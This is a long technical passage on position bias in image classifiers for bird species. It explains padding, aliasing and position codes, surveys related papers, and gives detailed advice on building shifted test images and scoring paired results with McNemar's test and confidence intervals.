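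To see how this produces a dependence on position, suppose that one of the maps responds to a cardinal's crest and that h_c is its value in cell c. In the simplest case, with a single fully connected layer, the crest adds Σ_c w_c · h_c to the score for "northern cardinal". Training changes each weight in proportion to the value it multiplies:

Δw_c = −η · (∂L/∂s) · h_c

Here s is the score, L is the error that training is meant to reduce, and η is the step size. If no training picture has a crest in the top-left cell, h_c is always zero there and the weight stays at its random starting value, apart from any general shrinking of weights the developers apply. That weight then doesn't help the network recognise a cardinal with its crest in that corner. With global average pooling, all 49 cells share one weight, so training on crests in the middle also adjusts the response to a crest in the corner.

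Most recent convolutional networks use global average pooling, but the problem returns if a developer flattens the feature maps of a pretrained network and trains a new fully connected layer on a small bird collection. With 60 pictures per species and 49 cells in each map, there would be little more than one picture per cell even if the birds were spread evenly over the frame.

### Why one pixel can change the answer

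Shifting a bird slightly can change the prediction even when the bird is far from any border. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by subsampling, for example by keeping only every second value. Suppose a map has a single high value in cell 4 and the network keeps the even-numbered cells. The value is kept, but if the bird moves so that the value is in cell 5, it is dropped and the average over the map changes. This error is called aliasing. After five rounds of halving, only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels are sure to leave the pattern intact.

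Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's answer. They shrank 1,000 ImageNet pictures so that the shorter side was 100 pixels, placed each at a random position in a 224-pixel frame and moved it by one pixel. When the rest of the frame was black, one version of ResNet-50 changed its answer for 29% of the pictures, and a version from a different software package did so for 20%. When they instead shifted a crop of the kind used in training, the figures were 14% and 6%.

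Blurring a feature map before subsampling spreads each value over several cells, so some of it always survives. This would solve the problem in a purely linear network, but real networks also set low values to zero. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a blurred and subsampled dot becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the next. Both add up to 8, but after values below 5 are set to zero, the first adds up to 0 and the second to 6. Networks with added blur still changed their answer for about 15% of the shrunken pictures.

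Vision transformers, a more recent design, still have this fault because they also subsample, cutting the picture into patches at fixed intervals. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT-Small, a transformer that classified 82.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when they counted a picture as correct only if the answer stayed right for every shift of up to six pixels in each direction. Their redesigned version fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but it took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original on the same eight processors.

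Aliasing depends on how the bird lines up with the sampling grid, which repeats across the whole frame. It should be no worse at the edge than in the centre, so it doesn't explain a centre-edge gap averaged over many birds. But it can make a comparison between two pictures of one bird misleading, because a label that changes when the bird moves 80 pixels might also have changed if it had moved only one. Classifying the bird at several nearby offsets in each place reduces this problem.

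### Position codes in transformers

Vision transformers need position codes because attention by itself treats the patches of a picture as an unordered set. A standard model learns these codes and starts with the list of numbers x[p] + γ[p] for each patch p, where x[p] comes from the pixels and γ[p] is the code for that place. A 224 × 224 pixel picture divided into 16 × 16 pixel patches has 196 places, each with its own code. If a bird moves exactly 16 pixels across or down, its patches keep their content but receive different codes. Most other moves also change the content of the patches. The later layers have to learn to treat a wing the same way whatever its code, but training provides few examples of wings in places where birds rarely appear.

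Attention compares two patches by taking the dot product of a list of numbers from each. A rotary position code first rotates pairs of numbers in each list by an angle proportional to the patch's position. Position then affects the dot product only through the difference between the two angles, which reflects how far apart the patches are and not where they are in the frame. A model with rotary codes might therefore not register absolute position.

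In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in DINOv3. The DINO models learn from pictures without labels, and developers often train a small classifier on top of their features. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its features. They used random noise and microscope pictures of materials, which look much the same all over. A score (R²) of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 or below means the probe does no better than guessing the average position.

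| Model | Position code | Training | Microscope pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT trained on ImageNet | learned | supervised | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| CLIP | learned | supervised | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 | rotary | supervised | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| DINOv2, base size | learned | self-supervised | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3, small-plus size | rotary | self-supervised | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Here "supervised" means trained with labels or captions. The type of position code doesn't explain the pattern, since EVA02 and DINOv3 both use rotary codes but are at opposite ends of the range. The kind of training matters more. Pawlowsky and colleagues tested whether rotary codes can supply absolute position by training a single attention layer to output each cell's coordinates from a fixed random input, and the layer succeeded. They suggest that the slowest rotations carry the information. The frame may also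 help, because a patch at the left edge has no neighbours on its left.

Supervised models may still encode position despite their low scores, because each probe was trained on only about 2.5% of the patches and could have missed a weak signal. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to predict each patch's exact position in ImageNet pictures. In both a supervised transformer and DINOv2, the probes were almost always right in the early layers and right about 20% of the time in the last layer, compared with less than 1% for guessing. DINOv2 kept the information for longer in the middle layers.

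Researchers disagree about how much position matters in DINOv2. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) compared features between pictures, for example to find the point on one animal that corresponds to a marked point on another. With DINOv3, a marked point on the left of one picture tended to match whatever was on the left of the other, especially in plain background. They estimated which directions in the features carry position by feeding the model a picture of pure noise, then removed those directions. At the most lenient setting, this raised the share of correctly matched points by 6.6 percentage points for DINOv3 but only 0.3 for DINOv2. They call the bias "markedly weaker" in DINOv2, whereas Pawlowsky and colleagues found strong position signals in both models.

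Both results can be right. A linear probe can pick out a few channels that vary with position and ignore the rest, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found a small number of such channels in DINOv2. Matching uses all the channels together, so a few positional ones may hardly affect it when the picture has a clear subject. For birds in natural photographs, the matching result is probably the better guide to how much position interferes, although neither paper tested species recognition.

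The papers also explain DINOv3's stronger bias differently. Cuttano and colleagues suspect a training step called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches stable, though they add that the position code may contribute. Pawlowsky and colleagues note that DINOv2 adds its position codes only at the start, while DINOv3 applies rotary codes in every layer. They found that individual channels became less positional with depth in DINOv2 and more positional in DINOv3. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes a system for operating electron microscopes, reports the same increase in DINOv3's later layers. Neither explanation is complete, because EVA02 has rotary codes without the bias and DINOv2 has a readable position signal without Gram anchoring.

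Even a very strong position signal in the patches need not reach the species label. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* splits the features of each patch into three parts:

f[p](picture) = μ + μ_pos[p] + μ_content[p](picture)

The first part is the overall average, the second is the average deviation at place p, and the third is what remains for the particular picture. The second part, which is purely positional, adds up to zero over all places by construction, so it cancels out and cannot change the label if a classifier averages the features of all the patches. This fails if the model weights some patches more than others, as a class token or the attention pooling in some versions of CLIP does.

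Position can also get into the third part. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced how features in DINOv2 and CLIP build on one another. In one example, a feature that responds to the bottom of the frame combines with one that responds to objects to form a detector for background at the bottom. The output of such a detector depends on both a patch's content and its position, so averaging doesn't remove the effect of position.

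### Why the harm depends on the training pictures

A network can register position without being worse at recognising birds near the edge. If many training images show birds there, training reduces the network's mistakes on them. Islam, Kowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with zero padding to classify small pictures from ten classes, placing each picture in a random cell of a grid on a black background so that all positions were covered evenly. Accuracy averaged over all cells was 82.9% on a three-by-three grid and 81.7% on a thirteen-by-thirteen grid. In the larger grid, 48 of the 169 cells lie along the border, so a serious weakness there would have lowered the average by more than 1.2 points.

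On a white background, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 24.9% as the grid grew for a network without padding, but only from 82.4% to 79.7% for the same kind of network with padding. Padding, the main source of position information in these networks, therefore made them better at recognising objects in varied places.

Training on centred pictures does little to correct a network's weakness at the edge of the frame. Suppose a hypothetical 1% of the training birds are near the edge and the network gets all of them wrong. These errors lower its training accuracy by one percentage point, which a small improvement on central birds would offset. Alsallakh and colleagues expect the uneven use of pixels to matter less for ImageNet, because most of its objects are away from the borders.

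Azulay and Weiss found that sensitivity to even one-pixel shifts depends on the training pictures. They compared each test picture with its ten most similar training pictures. A shift almost never changed the answer for the test pictures with the closest matches, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for those with the poorest matches. In the "Tibetan terrier" class, for instance, almost every picture shows a centred close-up of the dog's face, so a picture taken from further away has poorer matches. The measure of similarity also reflects the subject's size and the clutter around it, so the result can't be attributed to position alone.

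A bird classifier needs training photos that show each species in many parts of the frame. If hawks appear all over the frame and chickadees only in the middle, the collection has plenty of birds near the edge, but the network cannot learn from them to recognise a chickadee there.

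## Making test pictures in which only the bird's position changes

To find out how a trained classifier handles a chickadee near the edge, a tester needs pictures of the same bird at many positions in the frame. Unless the background is a single flat colour, moving the bird also changes something else in the picture. A bird that moves across a fixed background covers a new part of it and leaves a gap where the bird used to be. If the background moves with the bird, new scenery enters at one side of the frame. Methods of moving a bird differ mainly in which of these side effects they have.

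The tester chooses the birds, fixes their size in the frame, lays out a grid of positions and makes a picture of every bird at every position. Leaving out awkward combinations makes the comparison between positions unreliable. If herons appear only in the middle because they don't fit in the corners, accuracy will differ between the middle and the corners for reasons unrelated to position.

### Choosing the birds

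The test pictures need correct labels, and many of ImageNet's animal labels are wrong. Luccioni and Rolnick, in *Bugs in the Data*, had experts check 13,450 of its pictures of wild animals and found that 12% were mislabelled. Birds had the lowest error rate, at 7%, but some bird classes are far worse. In the "crane" class, 22% of the pictures show herons or egrets instead. In the "goldfinch" class, 90% are mislabelled, mostly because they show an American bird while the label names a European one.

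Wrong labels shrink a centre-edge gap but don't usually create one. With 7% of the labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points comes out at about 9.3, and with 90% wrong, at 1. A network trained on ImageNet may also have learned to label the American bird "goldfinch", in which case its wrong answers count as correct. It is safer to drop such classes or use an expert-curated collection such as NABirds. Luccioni and Rolnick also found blurred pictures, stuffed toys and collages, in which position in the frame means little. One collage had an American coot in only one of its side panels.

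The whole bird should be visible, with nothing in front of it. *SI-SCORE* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) built a test set by pasting objects onto backgrounds. It left out every object that annotators had tagged as occluded or truncated, and other incomplete objects were removed by hand. For a similar test, Wloka and Tsotsos (2020), in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, also rejected objects less than 50 pixels long, because they would look artificial when enlarged. Such strict rules leave few pictures. Only 22 of Wloka and Tsotsos's 284 objects were birds, and only one of those was swimming. A quick check for truncation is to reject any bird whose bounding box touches the edge of the original photograph.

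Keeping only the birds that the classifier recognises in the centre can make its accuracy appear to depend on position when it does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier always recognises 70 of 100 birds, never recognises 10, and recognises the other 20 half the time, wherever they are in the frame. It will score about 80% at every position. If the tester keeps only the 80 birds that the classifier got right in the centre, the classifier will get about 75 of them right at the edge, and its score will appear to fall from 100% to 94%.

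### Size, room to move and the grid

Scaling each bird so that the longer side of its box has a fixed length keeps the bird's proportions. Fatima and colleagues instead resized every box to a square, which stretches or squashes most birds. That distortion is the same at every position, so it can't cause an accuracy gap between positions on its own, but it may lower accuracy at all of them.

In a square frame F pixels wide, a bird b pixels wide can move (F − b)/2 pixels from the centre before it touches an edge. For an 84-pixel bird in a 224-pixel frame, that is 70 pixels. If the tester moves the bird by sliding the frame over a wider photograph, the photograph must extend F − b = 140 pixels on each side of the bird, so it must be 2F − b = 364 pixels wide at that scale.

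| Width of the bird | Furthest move from the centre | Width of photograph needed | Bird's largest share of that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 84 pixels | 392 pixels | 14% |
| 84 pixels | 70 pixels | 364 pixels | 23% |
| 112 pixels | 56 pixels | 336 pixels | 33% |

These figures assume that the bird is in the middle of the wide photograph. If it is to one side, the side with less background must still have the full 140 pixels. Placing the bird in the corners also requires 140 pixels above and below it. In a 3:2 landscape photograph, a square 84-pixel box then covers at most 3.6% of the picture. Most birds in CUB-200-2011 are far too large for that, so iNat2017, which has smaller birds, is a better source. The original file also needs enough detail, because enlarging a 30-pixel bird to 84 pixels only blurs it.

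The best size for the bird depends on the classifier. If the bird is so small that the classifier is close to guessing even when it is in the centre, accuracy can't fall much when the bird moves to the edge. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, shrank whole pictures of six species of Japanese raptor, then enlarged them again to 224 pixels before classifying them. Convolutional networks stayed within five percentage points of their full accuracy if the shrunken picture was at least 112 to 128 pixels wide. Two large self-supervised transformers needed only 48 to 64. The birds had fewer pixels than that because they filled only part of the picture, but telling 200 species apart probably takes more detail than telling six apart. The surest way to choose a size is to run a short pilot with central birds at several sizes.

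A five-by-five grid with 35 pixels between positions puts the outermost 84-pixel birds flush with the edges. Spacing the positions 32 pixels apart instead leaves a 6-pixel gap at the edges but makes aliasing less of a problem, because every bird then lines up the same way with the sampling grid of a typical ResNet and with a transformer's 16-pixel patches. Wloka and Tsotsos expected accuracy to change fastest near the border, so they put more of their positions there, at 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10 pixels from it and then at wider intervals.

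The grid should include positions at all four sides of the frame, since uneven padding can make results at the left edge differ from those at the right. It should also include a mirror image of every picture. A bird that faces right looks out of the frame at the right-hand edge and into it at the left, so only the mirrored copies can separate the effect of the side from the effect of the direction the bird faces.

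### How birds at the edge lose part of their bodies

The most common error in these tests is to let the usual centre crop cut off part of the off-centre birds. The crop removes 16 pixels from each side of a 256-pixel picture, so a bird 84 pixels wide and flush with one edge loses 19% of its width. If the bird is in a corner, a square box 84 pixels wide around it loses about 34% of its area. A central bird loses nothing, so a classifier that doesn't depend on position could still do worse on birds at the edge.

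The loss is slightly smaller when the tester builds the picture at 224 pixels and forgets that the software will resize it. The 84-pixel bird grows to 96 pixels before the crop, so it loses 17% of its width at an edge and 31% of its area in a corner. The crop cuts off part of any bird less than 14 pixels from the edge of the original picture. Larger input sizes don't help if the proportions stay the same, as when the software resizes to 512 pixels and crops to 448.

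The solution is to build every picture at the model's input size and skip both the resizing and the crop, as Fatima and colleagues did. Software libraries often supply these steps with the model, so the tester has to switch them off. For a model with a 384-pixel input, rebuilding the pictures from the original photographs is better than enlarging the 224-pixel ones. The tester can quickly check whether birds in the corners have been cut off by looking at a few of the pictures exactly as they enter the network.

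The design of the test can also cause truncation. Yung and colleagues placed the centre of each object on a 21-by-21 grid that reached the edges of the frame, so an object in the corner could be three-quarters hidden. At the size they used, 20% of the picture, a square object fits entirely inside the frame at only 121 of the 441 positions. They had tried removing pictures with less than 95% of the object in view, but this left almost none near the edges. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on CUB-200-2011 birds at the edge of the frame, and their examples show partly visible birds. Lower accuracy on such pictures could come from the missing parts, the position or both.

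### What else changes when the bird moves

| Method | What changes besides position | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slide the crop window over a wide photograph | Scenery at the sides of the frame | Main test, if the photographs are wide enough |
| Paste the bird once into a wide scene, then slide the window | The same scenery, while the paste seam stays constant | Main test for tightly framed birds |
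| Paste the bird at each position in one scene | What is behind and around the bird, how plausible it looks, any trace left by inpainting | Tests that need a fixed background, such as those for central selection |
| Wrap the picture round | A seam appears inside the frame | Quick check on plain sky or water |
| Shift the picture and fill the gap with a flat colour | A blank strip appears | Rarely, since a cut-out bird on a wholly flat background is better |
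| Render a 3D scene | The view of the bird, if the camera turns or moves | Tests that must also control pose and light |
| Collect off-centre photographs | Size, pose, background and photographer | Confirming a result on ordinary pictures |

### Sliding the window

Sliding the window should usually be the first choice because it keeps the bird with its immediate surroundings. A mallard sits on the same patch of water, with the same reflection and light, whether it is in the middle of the frame or in a corner. The bird is never cut out of the photograph, so there is no seam around it. Its brightness also stays the same, whereas photographing it in a corner would make it darker if the lens darkens the corners.

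Wloka and Tsotsos used a version that also works for tightly framed subjects. They pasted each object once into a scene at least 1,600 pixels wide and high and cut 800-pixel windows from it. Any flaw in the paste was therefore the same whether the object appeared at the centre or the edge. They chose this design because earlier researchers had moved an object within a scene and attributed the changes in a network's output to interference from other objects. Their own scenes contained only one object of a kind the network had learned to recognise.

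Changing the bird's position in the frame also changes which scenery is visible. When an 84-pixel bird moves from the centre to one side, 69% of the new frame overlaps with the old one. When it moves to a corner, only 47% does. Frames with the bird at the far left and far right share only the 84 columns of pixels that contain the bird. A frame with the bird at one edge also includes scenery up to 140 pixels from the bird on one side, compared with 70 in the central frame. A feeder or second bird in that extra scenery may change the classifier's answer.

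Checking the whole 364-pixel area for other birds removes the worst cases. Plain surroundings help too, and with many photographs the remaining differences partly average out. Each window must stay inside the photograph, because anything the software uses to fill an empty part will appear only in the edge pictures.

It is best to resize the photograph once and then cut all the windows from it at whole-pixel offsets. Resizing each window separately can give the bird slightly different pixels in each picture. Saving the windows as JPEG files has a similar effect, because JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels, and the bird will line up differently with the blocks in each picture. A lossless format such as PNG avoids this.

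### Cutting out and pasting

A tester can paste any bird onto any background, but the bird won't fit equally well everywhere in the scene. A duck floating on a pond in the middle of the picture would be in the sky if it were moved to the top. Wloka and Tsotsos dealt with this by marking where in each scene an object could plausibly be, with separate regions for flying, walking and swimming birds.

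The background alone can affect accuracy considerably. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of animal and vehicle onto eight kinds of background, always in the centre. Li used one group of classifiers to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy, which included trucks on the sea and aeroplanes on buildings, and then tested other classifiers on new photographs. These other classifiers got 43.7% right with that pairing and 50.3% with random ones. In a position test, a drop of that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of position. Implausible backgrounds don't fully explain the drop, since buildings appear in 37% of the aeroplane photographs in Li's source collection.

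The bird's outline also needs care. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out either along their bounding boxes or along outlines drawn by Segment Anything, a program that separates objects from their backgrounds. With 84-pixel objects in the centre of their own inpainted backgrounds, ResNet-50 recognised 62.2% of the box cut-outs but only 45.2% of the outlined ones. They attribute this gap to inaccurate outlines, especially around small, thin objects such as insects, and a bird's legs and bill are also thin. But a box cut-out includes some of the original background, which may have helped the network, so the gap probably overstates the effect of bad outlines.

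Li measured the effect of pasting by putting each object back onto its own surroundings. This changed the number of right answers by at most 8 out of 800 for 18 of 20 classifiers on the first set of photographs, but for only 14 on the second. Pasting therefore affects some classifiers more than others, even when the background stays the same. Blurring the outline or trimming it by one pixel changed the effect of Li's hardest pairing by no more than 0.3 percentage points, so the exact treatment of the edge mattered less there.

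In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) moved objects to the four corners of the photographs they came from and measured the seams. They compared how sharply the pixels change in a thin ring around the pasted object and around the same object in its original place. The ratio of pasted to original averaged 1.01, and fading the edge over three pixels lowered it to 0.96. Removing the pictures with the strongest seams didn't change the direction of their results. This measure can't detect every fault, because a bird lit from the left in a scene lit from the right can still have a smooth outline.

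Moving a bird within its own photograph also leaves a hole where the bird was. Agarwal and colleagues' published algorithm blanks out the object's old position but lists no step for filling it, so following it literally would leave a bird-shaped black patch. Their check that the background is unchanged would not detect the patch, because it excludes the areas around the object's old and new positions.

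Inpainting software can fill the hole with invented background. Fatima and colleagues widened each object's outline before filling it, so that none of the object's edge would remain. But shadows and reflections lie outside the outline, and *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025) notes that inpainting methods often fail to remove them when given only the object's mask. A duck's reflection could therefore stay in the pond after the duck has been moved. The tester can draw a larger mask that includes the reflection, though the same paper reports that inpainting with such masks often altered the rest of the background.

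Inpainting is especially risky in a position test because most birds were originally in the middle of the picture. A bird pasted back there covers the inpainted area, while a bird pasted at the edge leaves it in view. Any trace of the inpainting is therefore more visible in the edge pictures, and a classifier that reacts to it will seem to have a centre bias. Using a scene that never contained a bird avoids this problem, but using an inpainted background from another bird photograph doesn't, since that bird was probably in the middle too.

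People can check the finished pictures. Agarwal and colleagues showed annotators 480 pairs of original and altered items, 40 of them with a moved object, and asked how well a caption fitted each version. For birds, a stricter check is to ask experienced birders to name the species without showing them the original. If the birders, like the classifier, do worse when the bird is at the edge, the pictures are probably the cause.

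### Wrapping, flat fills and rendering

Wrapping a picture round moves everything sideways and brings whatever leaves on the right back in on the left. This keeps every pixel and doesn't require a wide photograph, but Michaeli and Soudry point out that it can create unnatural artefacts. A 70-pixel shift leaves a vertical seam 70 pixels from one edge, which the central picture doesn't have. The seam may be invisible against a clear sky. Vertical shifts are worse because they usually join the ground to the sky.

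Shifting the picture and filling the gap with black has a similar fault. A 70-pixel shift leaves a black strip across 31% of the frame, again only in the off-centre pictures. Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that black surroundings can make the border look atypical, and they also tried filling the space with weighted averages of nearby pixels. That removes the hard edge but leaves a large smooth area, which also looks unnatural.

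A flat colour works much better when it is the entire background. A cut-out bird on plain grey can go anywhere in the frame without uncovering anything, so only its position changes. But the pictures look nothing like ordinary photographs, and a drop in accuracy on them may not carry over to ordinary photographs. It is worth using several colours, because if the fill is the average colour that the software subtracts from every picture, it becomes zero and matches the zero padding in the first layer, which could hide part of the border effect.

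Rendering a 3D scene gives the tester control over light, pose and viewpoint. Wloka and Tsotsos mention it as a way to avoid the inconsistencies of combining several photographs, but they chose pasting because it was simpler and needed less computing. Turning the virtual camera to move the bird within the frame also changes the perspective, and a wide-angle view stretches objects near the edge. Rendering one large picture and cropping it at different positions avoids both problems. The model bird must have accurate plumage, because if the classifier can't recognise it in the centre, testing it at the edge reveals little about the effect of position.

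### Collecting photographs of off-centre birds

Ordinary photographs have no seams or invented backgrounds, but the off-centre ones differ from the central ones in many ways besides the bird's position. For example, photographers often leave space in front of a flying bird, so a bird near the left edge is more likely to face right. Chew and colleagues compared 105 photographs with the object in the centre and 313 with it off-centre, using bounding boxes to check the division. The groups also differed in the object's arrangement, since the central ones showed it on top of something and the off-centre ones included objects underneath.

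Pictures of off-centre birds are also scarce. In Waterbirds, a collection made by pasting birds from CUB-200-2011 onto land and water scenes, most birds are near the centre. *$A^2$* (2026) sorted the Waterbirds test pictures by the bird's distance from the centre and found that a central crop 128 pixels wide missed the bird completely in the furthest 1%, which is only 58 pictures. If a classifier gets about 80% of them right, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a moderate effect of position would be hard to detect.

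Matching each off-centre bird with a central one of the same species, size and pose makes the comparison fairer, but leaves even fewer photographs to use. If an off-centre photograph is wide enough, a better match is a crop with the same bird in the middle.

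## Scoring the test and deciding what a drop means

The tester runs the classifier on a picture of every bird at every position and records the top label and the full list of scores for each picture. Several measures can summarise these records, but each leaves something out. None can identify the cause of a drop in accuracy on its own, so the test also needs control pictures.

### The measures and what they hide

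The simplest measure is the accuracy A(p), the share of birds that the classifier labels correctly at grid position p. A map of these accuracies shows where in the frame the classifier does badly, but not whether it mislabels the same birds at every position or different birds at different positions.

The centre-edge gap is A(centre) − A(edge), where A(edge) is usually an average over several outer positions. That average can hide large differences between positions. *CIVET* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, with objects placed in a nine-by-nine grid. When asked where the object was, the models did best in the corners and the centre, so an average over the whole outer ring would have combined high scores in the corners with lower scores along the sides.

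Accuracy in the centre also limits how large the gap can be. For small single objects, Chew and colleagues measured one version of CLIP at 19.1% accuracy in the centre and 15.7% off-centre. The gap is only 3.4 points, but the model lost more than a sixth of its correct answers.

Yung and colleagues allow for this by dividing the accuracy at each position by the accuracy at the model's best position and giving the result as a percentage. This ratio doesn't show how good the classifier is, since 80% against 86% and 40% against 43% both give 93%. It also rises when accuracy improves by the same number of points everywhere. If accuracy went from 50% to 90% in the centre and from 40% to 80% at the edge, relative accuracy at the edge would rise from 80% to 89%, although the gap would still be 10 points. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that relative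 accuracy improved more in the outer parts of the frame than in the inner parts as the pretraining set grew. To judge how much the dependence on position shrank, we also need the gap in points.

Another measure is the share of birds whose label changes between the centre and the edge. It is the opposite of what Shifman and Weiss (2024) call consistency in *Lost in Translation*. They slid a 224-pixel window over slightly larger ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50 changed its label for 5.5% of one-pixel shifts. A tester therefore needs the rate for one-pixel shifts as a baseline for interpreting the rate for a 70-pixel move. The measure also counts changes from one wrong species to another, so it doesn't show whether the changes made the labels less accurate.

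A stricter version counts a bird as stable only if no allowed shift changes its label. By that standard, ResNet-50 failed on about 14% of the pictures with one-pixel shifts and about 30% with nine-pixel shifts, the largest that Shifman and Weiss tried. Testing more positions gives each bird more chances to fail, so results from grids of different sizes aren't comparable.

The score margin can reveal a weaker response before the label changes. For a bird of species y, it is

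m = s_y − max s_k, over all species k other than y,

where s is the score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The margin is positive when the label is right. Suppose the probability of the right species falls from 0.999 to 0.99 and its only rival takes the rest. The probability has fallen by less than one percentage point, but the margin has dropped from 6.9 to 4.6.

A large fall in the margin may have no practical effect if the bird was easy to begin with. Margins from different models are on different scales. A few extreme birds can dominate the average, so the median is worth reporting too. The sign of each change also matters. Azulay and Weiss reported the mean absolute change in a score, which suits their question about instability. But gains and losses both increase this measure, so it can be large even when there is no centre bias.

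Whichever score is used, the average should include every bird. Wloka and Tsotsos averaged their detector's confidence only over the objects it found, and reported the missed ones separately. Such an average can mislead when read alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector finds all 100 birds when they are in the centre, 80 with a confidence of 0.90 and 20 harder ones with 0.40, for an average of 0.80. When the same birds are at the edge, it misses the 20 harder ones and finds the other 80 with a confidence of 0.85. The average rises to 0.85, although the detector did worse on every bird.

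### A paired example

Suppose that a tester places 1,000 birds in the centre and at one edge position, with these invented results:

| | Right at the edge | Wrong at the edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the centre | 770 | 90 | 860 |
| Wrong in the centre | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 86% in the centre and 80% at the edge, a gap of 6 points. Only the 120 birds with different results in the two places contribute to it. With b = 90 birds right only in the centre, c = 30 right only at the edge and n = 1,000, the standard error of the gap is

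√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √116.4 / 1,000, or about 1.1 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 3.9 to 8.1 points.

McNemar's test checks whether the 120 birds could have split so unevenly by chance. Its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 120 = 30.

If position made no difference, the two groups should be about the same size. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 in only about one test in 20, and would reach 30 in fewer than one in ten million.

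Someone who had only the two accuracies would have to treat them as coming from different birds. The standard error would then be 1.7 points and the interval would extend 3.3 points either way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the difference for language models that answer the same questions. The variance of a difference between two scores is

(Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) − 2 Cov(s₁, s₂)) / n,

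and the covariance is positive when the same questions are hard both times. The same birds also tend to be hard in both places. Without pairing, the tester in the example would need about 2,400 birds in each place to get an equally narrow interval.

Readers also cannot calculate the paired interval from the two accuracies alone. With accuracies of 86% in the centre and 80% at the edge, the classifier could have recognised anywhere from 60 to 200 birds only in the centre, so the interval could extend between 1.5 and 3.6 points either way. The accuracies also don't show that the classifier recognised 30 birds only at the edge. If many of these birds belong to a few species, the classifier may be using position as evidence of species.

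Results cannot be paired when the central and off-centre pictures are different photographs. The same version of CLIP was 62.9% accurate on Chew and colleagues' 105 central photographs and 31.9% accurate on their 313 off-centre ones. That gap of 31 points is far too large to be due to chance, but its confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, so a gap of 6 points would have been indistinguishable from chance.

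Tests of single species are small even with pairing. Suppose the classifier recognises 8 of 60 song sparrows only in the centre and 2 only at the edge, a gap of 10 points. The ordinary McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.058, and the exact version, which textbooks often recommend for small samples, gives 0.109. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against both the exact version and the one with a "continuity correction" because they miss too many real differences. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and here gives 0.065. Its false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they calculated. Even so, a tester who checks 200 species separately should expect up to ten false alarms.

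### Many positions, few birds

A five-by-five grid has 16 outer positions, so 1,000 birds produce 16,000 answers at the edge. These answers aren't independent, because a bird that is hard to recognise in one corner is probably hard to recognise in the next. Miller found that ignoring this dependence in one reading test with many questions about each passage made the standard error three times too small.

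The analysis should use one number per bird, which is its score in the centre (1 if the classifier recognises it, 0 if not) minus the share of outer positions where the classifier recognises it. The drop is the average of these differences over all birds, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √1,000. If several pictures come from one burst of photographs, the burst should count as a single unit. Li similarly calculated intervals by resampling the source photographs, because each one went into eight composite images.

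Testing several nearby offsets at each position limits the effect of aliasing and also reduces the noise. A one-pixel shift can change a classifier's answer, much as asking a question again can change a language model's. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation in a model's answers to the same question typically adds more noise to comparisons of language models than the choice of questions does. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four answers to each question halves the variance. Averaging will probably help less with bird classifiers, because they get most birds either right at all the nearby offsets or wrong at all of them.

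Picking the worst position after seeing the results exaggerates the effect of position. Even if position had no effect, and 120 of the 1,000 birds were classified correctly at one position and wrongly at another purely by chance for any two positions, the worst of the 24 off-centre positions would average about 1.5 points below the centre. Accuracy relative to the best position has a similar problem, because the best position's score is partly luck.

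Choosing the worst of many positions can exaggerate the drop. Li had this problem on a larger scale after searching 40,320 pairings of objects and backgrounds for the hardest one. The estimated drop was 7.4 points, with a lower bound of 5.2 points before correcting for the search and 1.3 points after. Li therefore measured the chosen pairing again on new photographs. A tester can similarly use half the birds to find the worst position and the other half to measure the drop there.

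Deciding in advance how large a gap would matter also helps. Li set a threshold of 3 points and required the lower bound of the interval for the drop to exceed it. The invented interval of 3.9 to 8.1 points would meet that requirement. Claiming that there is no drop also requires a threshold. If the measured gap is 0.5 points and the interval extends 2.1 points either way, the true gap could be as large as 2.6 points. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 4,600 birds if the result differs between the two positions for 12% of them.

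### Control conditions

A reliable gap could still be due to something other than position. Each of these controls changes one of the other possible causes:

| Control | Compare it with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The bird in the centre with the same part missing as at the edge | The whole bird in the centre | Truncation |
| A smaller bird in the centre | The full-size bird in the centre | Size |
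| The same scene without the bird | The scene with the bird | What the classifier infers from the background |
| The bird on a flat colour, in both places | The bird in its scene, in both places | The background's contribution to the gap |
| The bird pasted back where it came from | The untouched photograph | Paste artefacts |
| The bird at the edge with another object in the centre | The bird at the edge with an empty centre | Competition from a central object |
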